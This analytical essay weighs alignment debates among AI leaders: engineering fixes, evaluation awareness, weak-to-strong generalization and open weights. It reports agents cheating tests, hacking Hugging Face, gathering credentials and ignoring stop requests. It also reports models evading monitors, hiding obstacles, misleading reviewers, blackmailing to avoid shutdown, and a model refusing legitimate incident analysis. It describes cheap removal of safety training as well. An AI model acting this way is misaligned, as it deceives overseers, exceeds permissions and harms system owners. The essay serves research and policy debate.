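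The evidence on the agents' aims is the most mixed. OpenAI called the actions misaligned, and no human had asked for them. But the agents were mostly trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI's first account described them as "hyperfocused" on that. Many had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent found it, so they continued the attack for days. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the extra effort earned them nothing.

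Both sides of the power-seeking dispute can find support here. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun gathering access, login details and information that might help the group. Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of convergence. But OpenAI also traced the behaviour to particular features of training, as Amodei would expect. Complex cheating had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and the training had reinforced it. OpenAI believes the secret communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

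Agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop, so the group was not a single mind with a plan. They were also easily led. One noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents wanted to harm people, or that they had a lasting aim beyond the group's success at the test. Still, knowing that an action was probably forbidden was not enough to stop an agent from taking it, which is worrying when the agent can break into other people's computers.

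OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so greater ability apparently doesn't have to bring this particular fault, although OpenAI wrote the test after it knew what to look for.

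## Can alignment be solved as an engineering problem along the way?

People who expect engineers to solve alignment along the way hope to keep seeing improvements like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A model misbehaves, its developer works out why, and the next model doesn't have the fault.

Aircraft makers have long worked like this. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Britain grounded the fleet, and investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal split from fatigue. Other manufacturers used the finding when designing their own jets.

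The same approach to AI depends on four conditions:

1. Failures show themselves, so developers know there is something to fix.
2. People can survive the failures, including those nobody expected.
3. Fixes carry over to stronger models.
4. Fixing keeps pace with capability.

The Comet investigation met all four, but it met the last only because the aircraft stayed on the ground while the investigators worked.

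### What the leaders mean by alignment

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that whether anyone loses control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can never reduce the risk to zero, but can make it "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

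Carelessness certainly makes AI more dangerous, but that does not mean care is enough to make it safe. A careful engineer in 1700 could not have built a safe jet, because the necessary science did not exist yet.

Sutskever thinks some of the science of alignment does not exist yet either, so he hopes a better way of learning will also make AI easier to align. He told Patel in November 2025 that a model's abilities to learn human values and to act on them are fragile, and suggested that both weaknesses were "instances of unreliable generalization".

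Sutskever finds some encouragement in evolution. It is easy to see how genes could make people want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal. It is harder to see how they make nearly everyone care about social standing, which no sense organ detects and the brain has to work out from many clues. He considered whether genes might point to a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He has no explanation that satisfies him, but the example shows that a learning system can reliably care about something abstract. The behavior that results is less reassuring, since people have done terrible things for social standing.

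Sutskever would like companies to build AI that cares about sentient life, meaning anything that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than making AI care about people alone, because the AI will be sentient too. People understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which he thinks is why they feel some empathy for animals. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so giving AI this aim might not keep people in control. Sutskever agreed that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion, but wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

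He also warned that people might not like the results if an extremely powerful system pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly. He suggested that the answer might be to avoid building the usual kind of reinforcement learning agent, and noted that a person pursues one reward, tires of it and moves on to another. These suggestions describe what to aim for, but not how to train a model that way. The main suggestion also assumes that AI will be sentient, and Li denies that today's chatbots are.

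Ng compares AI with electric motors and sees its safety as much like that of other engineered products. On this view, alignment is part of quality control. In his Senate statement of December 2023, he judged that the models of the time were already very good at avoiding accidental harm, as opposed to deliberate harm by a skilled attacker. He recognizes that products can have hidden faults, and told the senators that many of social media's problems had come to light through whistleblowers, journalists, academics and luck.

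Hassabis's view is close to Amodei's. He said at Davos in January 2026 that researchers could solve the technical problem with enough time and cooperation. Legg told Patel in October 2023 that containing a very capable system would probably not work, so developers should build one that understands ethics and reasons carefully about what it does. Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that developers would have to keep both containing and aligning such a system forever. Schulman told Patel in May 2024 that companies might need to slow down if AGI came early, and that August he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment. Karpathy described models that learn to fool the systems that score them in an October 2025 interview, but neither he nor Li has a known position on whether engineering can solve alignment.

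### From a cleaning robot to superalignment

Amodei and Schulman treated AI accidents as an engineering subject in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which they wrote with Chris Olah and three other researchers. The paper covers how ordinary machine-learning systems could do unintended harm and mostly leaves superintelligence aside.

Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer. If it was rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or stop looking. Its owner could not check everything it did, so it would have to learn from occasional feedback. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happened. It might also have learned habits in a factory that were dangerous in an office.

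The robot that stops looking is an example of what the paper calls reward hacking. The paper correctly identified this problem in 2016, years before language models could cause much trouble, but ten years later developers are still struggling to eliminate it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated in METR's tests.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI called the problem superalignment and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then have many copies of it do most of the remaining work.

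Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. A month later Sutskever announced SSI, which adopted the fourth condition as company policy, saying it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead.

### Failures that stay hidden

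Many failures are easy to see. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they knew were off limits (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Such incidents are bad, but developers also learn from them.

The worry is that some failures appear only when a model thinks nobody is testing it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment, but the model had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with this recognition, some of the bad behaviour returned.

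Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, undermines the ordinary statistics of testing. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high would produce a clean record only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use. If the model can recognise tests, 3,000 clean results are compatible with almost any rate of misbehaviour outside them.

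The problem persists in newer models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that OpenAI was evaluating it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement adds that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, so a drop in visible faults is reassuring only if the model is not leaving more of them unreported.

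Reading a model's written reasoning used to partly address this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team has therefore shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could help within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

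People who supervise agents have a more ordinary version of the same problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose reports convinced reviewers that the agents had accomplished something when they hadn't. This sometimes happened even when AI reviewers had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made them less critical.

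A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, mentions that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier, a program that screens use of its models for chemical and biological dangers. Under Amodei's theory, this could be explained as a lapse of care. But Anthropic takes more care than most companies, so the lapse is also evidence of how much care the theory requires.

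### How much the safeguards contribute

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It adds that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that dangerous tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

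In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had looked at a narrower case involving Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with the "very low" risk rating but was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk really was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

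METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument better than they could judge its models.

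This is the most important evidence on the second condition. According to METR, people have survived AI's failures so far largely because the models were not capable of much worse. That protection disappears as models improve, even if nobody makes a mistake. In November METR reached a similar verdict on a different part of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

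Developers could in principle replace this protection with several layers of safeguards. Three monitors that each miss one dangerous act in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent. If the same trick fools all three, they still miss one in ten. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about the Alignment Research Center, argues that methods of control will probably fail together once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when an adviser points it out. It adds that nobody knows when this will happen, and that it may well be before AI is broadly superhuman. The argument is plausible for anything that relies on human judgement. It applies less to a crude barrier such as a disconnected cable, though the barriers around OpenAI's agents in July turned out to have holes.

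### The weak-to-strong experiment

Sutskever helped design the best-known test of the third condition, whether fixes and supervision carry over to stronger models. He, Leike and ten other OpenAI researchers described it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023). People will eventually have to supervise AI that knows more than they do, but nobody can test that directly before such AI exists, so the test uses a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

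The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find the best it could do. They tried this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer.

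The large model could have learned to copy the small one's mistakes. The hope was that it already understood the subject from pretraining and needed the labels only to learn what its supervisor wanted. The researchers measured how far this happened by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 80. A student that reaches 72 has recovered 12 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The PGR would be 0 if the student matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

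When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's. The idea works surprisingly well, but no method worked everywhere, and the student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap in predicting people's preferences. That failure is the most serious because developers use such predictions to train models to behave well.

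The researchers acknowledged limits to the analogy. A future model will be very good at predicting what people believe, and may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the true one. A small model's peculiar errors are harder to copy, so the student models in the experiment were less likely to learn to imitate their supervisors' mistakes. The students were also trained on human writing about tasks that people do well, whereas nobody has written down how to do superhuman work. Calculating a PGR also requires a ceiling, which requires correct answers, and nobody will have those for work that people can't check.

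The experiment also doesn't fully measure alignment. A high PGR means that a model uses its capabilities to do the task its supervisor intended. It doesn't show what the model would do if it had a reason to mislead the supervisor.

Later theory has mostly made the limits more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors, and finds that the main limits come from the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalize well and have a realistic idea of how often it is right. If the student trains on the supervisor's labels for too long, it will start to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the student beats the supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. These results are useful to engineers, but requiring the supervisor to generalize well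 means that human supervisors would need to judge well in just the cases where the student knows much more than they do.

### Whether alignment training carries over

By 2026 researchers could study the third condition in models that had behaved badly. Kutasov and colleagues did so in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists as a case study of how well safety training generalizes. They started with fictional dilemmas like those in which earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

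The obvious remedy, training a model on dilemmas like those in the test, improved its test score but not its results on separate audits, so the test became less informative and the model was not much safer. Training older Claude models to advise *people* on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training cases looked quite different from the test. Training on stories in which AIs behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

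This is probably the best evidence for Amodei's side, because it shows existing methods producing a fix that also works in unfamiliar situations. But it is easier for a fix to carry over to new situations than from a weaker model to a stronger one, and the models were not Anthropic's latest.

OpenAI had less luck with a related idea. It gave models documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic tests of chat and agents, models given either set of documents scored about the same. OpenAI described its results as preliminary and did not rule out other versions of the technique.

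In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He works for the company that produced *Teaching Claude Why*, so he presumably knows the paper's good results, but they seem to be the exception so far. His remark closely resembles Sutskever's diagnosis of a year earlier, though his company's chief executive puts more faith in care.

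The incidents of summer 2026 support the same conclusion. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times during security tests. A third party had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models reach the internet. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in one of its own tests. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back.

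Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fuller explanation, blaming poor security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in the system cards of earlier models. They had therefore been visible, as the first condition requires, and trained people had documented them, but they persisted in models strong enough to break into somebody else's computers.

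Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most models of late 2025 pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, LessWrong). He used a chart by Olah that ranks how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with problems like the steam engine and then the Apollo programme in between. Engineers built steam engines by trial and error before anyone understood thermodynamics. The Apollo programme needed much more theory and planning, because its astronauts could not come back for repairs. On this chart, Ng's view of AI belongs near the steam engine, and Amodei's somewhere between the steam engine and Apollo.

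### Whether fixing keeps pace

Whether researchers can keep up with the faults in AI models depends on how fast they fix them relative to how fast the models improve. Suppose a company's models acquire ten new faults each time their abilities double, and its researchers can fix ten faults a year. If abilities double once a year, the researchers keep up. If abilities double twice a year, the researchers fall ten faults further behind every year, even though they work as fast as before. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before matters a great deal, unless the repairs sped up too.

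Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. It improved scores on public tests of all ten without making the models less capable. In an earlier experiment, Claude looked for better ways for weak models to teach stronger ones. This setup is close to the automated researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023.

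But Claude was working to improve benchmark scores, and *Teaching Claude Why* had shown that a model can improve on a test without improving in general. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the whole field lacks settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, and making a model more capable involves more of that work than finding out whether it can be trusted. AI assistance could therefore speed up both and still widen the gap between them.

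When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he in effect conceded that this condition was not being met. If repairs had been keeping pace, he would have had little reason to ask for an extra year or two of alignment research. Even if he was looking ahead to faults that would become dangerous in 2027, the condition was already failing at least in part. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety, and Anthropic's two known faults had persisted across several system cards.

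That does not refute the engineering view. Britain restored the fourth condition for the Comet by grounding it, and Amodei wants to restore it for AI by slowing down. The objection does rule out the version in which companies develop AI as fast as the market allows and still find time to fix it. Ng's position seems closest to that version. He would regulate finished applications but not the technology itself, so he relies on repairs keeping up without government help until a product appears.

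### Whether Amodei and Sutskever still disagree in principle

Sutskever has also shifted, and his new support for gradual release strengthens the case for the first condition. A company that builds superintelligence in private, as SSI originally planned to, loses most of that condition's benefit because outsiders can't notice faults in a system they haven't seen.

He mainly wanted people to see powerful AI, which would do more to make a danger visible than to find faults, so his reason was not quite an engineer's. But he also expected a new system to go through a period of trial and error as it learned each job, when faults would presumably turn up.

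The two now differ mostly in degree on what to do next. Both want rival companies to cooperate and the public to see AI at each stage, and both would limit how quickly or how far its power grows. Sutskever told Patel that he expected companies' alignment strategies to converge as the right one became clearer.

They still seem to differ in principle about the third condition. Amodei thinks developers can make AI safe by improving their current training and safeguards, given enough time. If Sutskever is right, values will remain fragile until somebody finds a better way for machines to learn, and developers will learn less from a year of patching current models than Amodei hopes. They could learn even less about later systems, since a different way of learning may cause different failures.

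Further experiments like *Teaching Claude Why* could help settle this. If teaching models the reasons for good behaviour keeps working as they get stronger, in audits they do not recognise as tests, Sutskever's missing principle will look unnecessary for alignment. If each new model needs its own fixes, as Lindsey's remark suggests, Amodei's extra year or two will look far too short.

The AI Futures Project, which thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, already considers it too short. Lifland does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to have AI speed up the research. The disagreement with Amodei is partly about how sure people should be before they go ahead. Someone who would accept a 5% chance of disaster can stop waiting much sooner than someone who wants it below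 0.1%.

Developers still haven't dealt with reward hacking in the ten years since 2016, which gives Lifland some support. For most of that time, though, few people worked on the problem, and they had only weak models to study, so the next few years could be much more productive than the last ten. OpenAI's four-year goal for superalignment is due in July 2027, ten months after its chief scientist called for a slowdown.

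## Is open access or concentrated power the greater danger?

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it and undo the developer's alignment training. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to keep strong models closed, but doing so can concentrate power, which is a reason to release them.

### What releasing weights does

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, see what people do with them or shut the model down. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a proposed requirement to keep a kill switch would exempt open-weight models, which cannot have one. The rule would therefore be lighter for the models that are hardest to stop.

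Safeguards offer little protection once a model is openly released, because anyone can retrain it on examples in which it complies with dangerous requests. Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). A LessWrong post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, criticizes Amodei's January 2026 essay for relying heavily on Claude's constitution, since training of that kind does little to protect an open model.

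Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by omitting certain branches of science from its training data, as the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo suggests on his blog, antirez. This is harder to reverse, since anyone who downloads the model would have to find the missing material and train on it.

Having a model's weights lets users study it, adapt it and run it without sending anyone their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs without a signal. Any company can host an open model, which also keeps prices down. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a million word fragments of output cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $50 from Claude Fable 5.

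Open weights are different from open research, which means publishing the data, code and methods so that others can repeat the work. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of the training data required by the standard definition of open source. James Landay argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science needs fully open models. When people use a model through a company's service instead, the model stays on the company's computers, and the company can refuse requests, record them or close accounts.

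### Who is afraid of what

Some people are mainly afraid that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023) is largely about how hard it is to contain powerful technology as it becomes cheap and spreads. Hassabis wants an official body to test models for these dangers before release. Amodei shares the fear but ranks it second to the danger that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people.

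Ng worries more about a few companies using regulation to shut out competitors. Li has focused on research, where universities and small developers depend on models they could not afford to build.

| Leader | Position on openness or power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Opposes a ban on open weights, but wants chip controls and compulsory tests | July 2026 |
| Hassabis | Wants a standards body with open-source representatives on its board | July 2026 |
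| Legg | No known public position | |
| Schulman | No known statement, though his company publishes the weights of its main model | 2026 |
| Sutskever | Wanted OpenAI to become less open, and feared one person controlling AGI | January 2016, September 2017 |
| Karpathy | No known view on which danger is greater, though he published nanochat's code | October 2025 |
| Ng | Thinks openness makes AI safer | July 2026 |
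| Li | Calls open versus closed an artificial binary | August 2026 |
| Suleyman | Wants states and companies to contain powerful technology | 2023 |

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Sutskever has held two of these fears at once. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, he emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about blogger Scott Alexander's essay on whether AI should be open. He wrote that if AI improved itself very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the results, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing for the time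 being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued the company.

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. In emails that came out in the same lawsuit, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and for the same reason thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They were also uneasy about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

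The two positions are compatible, because an organisation can keep dangerous methods secret from outsiders and also accept limits on control that protect everyone from its insiders. But secrecy makes those limits harder to enforce, because outsiders know less about what the organisation is doing. OpenAI later relied on a nonprofit board that could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

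Alexander has since changed his mind about part of the argument that Sutskever was answering. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he explains that in 2016 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and turn anyone into a leading developer. Training turned out to need enormous computers, so somebody who downloads a model can use it but cannot easily build a better one. This makes Sutskever's example less worrying when applied to individuals, but it still fits a government with an overwhelming amount of hardware, which is the case Amodei worries about most.

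### The letter of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, partly because it suspected Chinese developers of copying American ones. A week later a group of technology companies protested in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

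The signatories argue that open weights spread AI through the economy, create competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They concede that developers can't control a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

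Many of the signatories had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, and start-ups that build on other companies' models want those models to be cheap. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. Signing committed them to oppose restrictions but did not require them to release anything. Days earlier, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

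Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign the letter. Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine from evidence whether open ones were more dangerous.

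Alexander has reason to call Amodei's statement ambiguous, since Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the test. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If nobody may release a model that fails, his policy would eventually keep the best open models off the market, even without a law banning them as a category.

### Ng, Li and the value of open models

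Ng thought the letter was well written and had already made a similar case. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) concludes that a closed model caused the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and that an open one helped the defence. While investigating the attack, Hugging Face asked a commercial model to analyse the records of the intrusion, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers, so no stolen passwords or other sensitive material went to an outside firm.

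ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* adds that the models best able to defend against such an attack are unreleased or available only to organisations with advance approval. Closed developers could fix part of this by approving more defenders. But a small company may not know that it needs approval until someone is inside its network, and even with approval, it may be unwilling to send its records to anyone else. The incident is good evidence that open models are useful in an emergency, but much weaker evidence on whether they help defenders more than attackers overall, because no criminal with an open model was involved.

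In his 2023 statement, Ng also compared open models with open-source software, telling the senators that some of the most secure software is open because anyone can look for flaws and someone soon fixes them. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it for everybody, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers can run valuable experiments on open weights that a company's service would not allow. When they find a fault, though, nobody can make people replace the copies they already have.

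Li's argument is about who gets to do research. In February 2025 she wrote in the Financial Times that limiting open access to models and computing tools would slow progress, especially for academics, who have far less money than companies. She had opposed California's SB 1047 for similar reasons. In August 2026 she told the Las Vegas audience that there were "shades of gray" between open and closed, according to Buntz. She gave the example of physics, where research is open but governments control uranium.

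Li's comparison is useful because it makes people ask what the uranium of AI is. If it is advanced chips, governments could control those and leave most models alone. If it is the weights of the few models that can help make a weapon, governments would have to control some models too, though probably not the ones a university laboratory can afford to run. Li has not said which she means.

Open weights also leave researchers dependent on companies, which can stop releasing their models. The Chinese company Alibaba used to publish its best models, but since late 2025 it has kept them closed and released only weaker ones, as The Batch reported.

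### Amodei's case for controlling chips

Amodei thinks the fight over open weights does not address the most dangerous case, a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and secret police. He therefore wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smugglers. Models improve with computing power and China can make only a limited number of good chips, so he argues that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones.

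He also wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Critics replied that AI companies had themselves trained on copyrighted work without asking. The signatories of the July letter want to keep distillation legal as an ordinary technique and punish only the unlawful kind. Amodei says he agrees.

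Kimi K3 is awkward for Amodei's argument about chips, because a Chinese company came within reach of the frontier despite years of American controls. He can answer that smuggling and distillation explain how it did so. The launch also gives him some support. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. A company without enough chips to serve its customers has a good reason to publish the weights and let others run the model. The controls seem to be limiting how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. That limit still matters to Amodei, who fears a country of millions of AI workers more than a single clever model.

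The policy has a drawback by Amodei's own account. In his January 2026 essay, he ranked those who might use powerful AI to seize control, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and finally AI companies themselves. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for a chief executive of one. These companies control huge data centres, understand the models better than anyone else and could try to manipulate the millions of people they talk to every day. He thought their governance deserved close scrutiny.

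Keeping chips in the United States reduces the first danger on his list but increases the second and fourth. He evidently thinks this trade-off is worthwhile because he trusts courts, elections and a free press to restrain companies and governments in a democracy. Someone who trusts them less could accept all his facts and still reject the policy.

### Marginal risk

Both sides can find alarming examples, so it helps to ask what a particular release would change. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what is already possible:

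marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people try to break into hospital computers each year, and 50 succeed with existing tools. If a new open model would raise that to 60, its marginal risk is 10 break-ins. If an equally good model is already available to download, the marginal risk is close to zero. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk the central test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it.

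The test can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten models in a row each make attacks 5% more common, a regulator who assesses each one separately may find them all acceptable. After the tenth, attacks are 63% more common than before the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

The best experiment on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of tasks in a real laboratory with either access to AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but chance could explain that too.

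This supports what Ng told the senators in 2023, that laboratory work is hard whatever a chatbot advises. But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and biologists with some training might benefit more than novices. And it measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, whereas the argument about weights is over how much an open model helps people who already have a closed one.

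Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case of high marginal risk. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the model too good at finding security flaws for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on Interconnects that the backlash against open weights after this news was too broad. People had called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and both alarms had passed. He is right that a false alarm should make people more careful about the next one, but Mythos had demonstrated that it could find security flaws, and even Ng, who dismissed the earlier alarms, accepted that this risk was legitimate.

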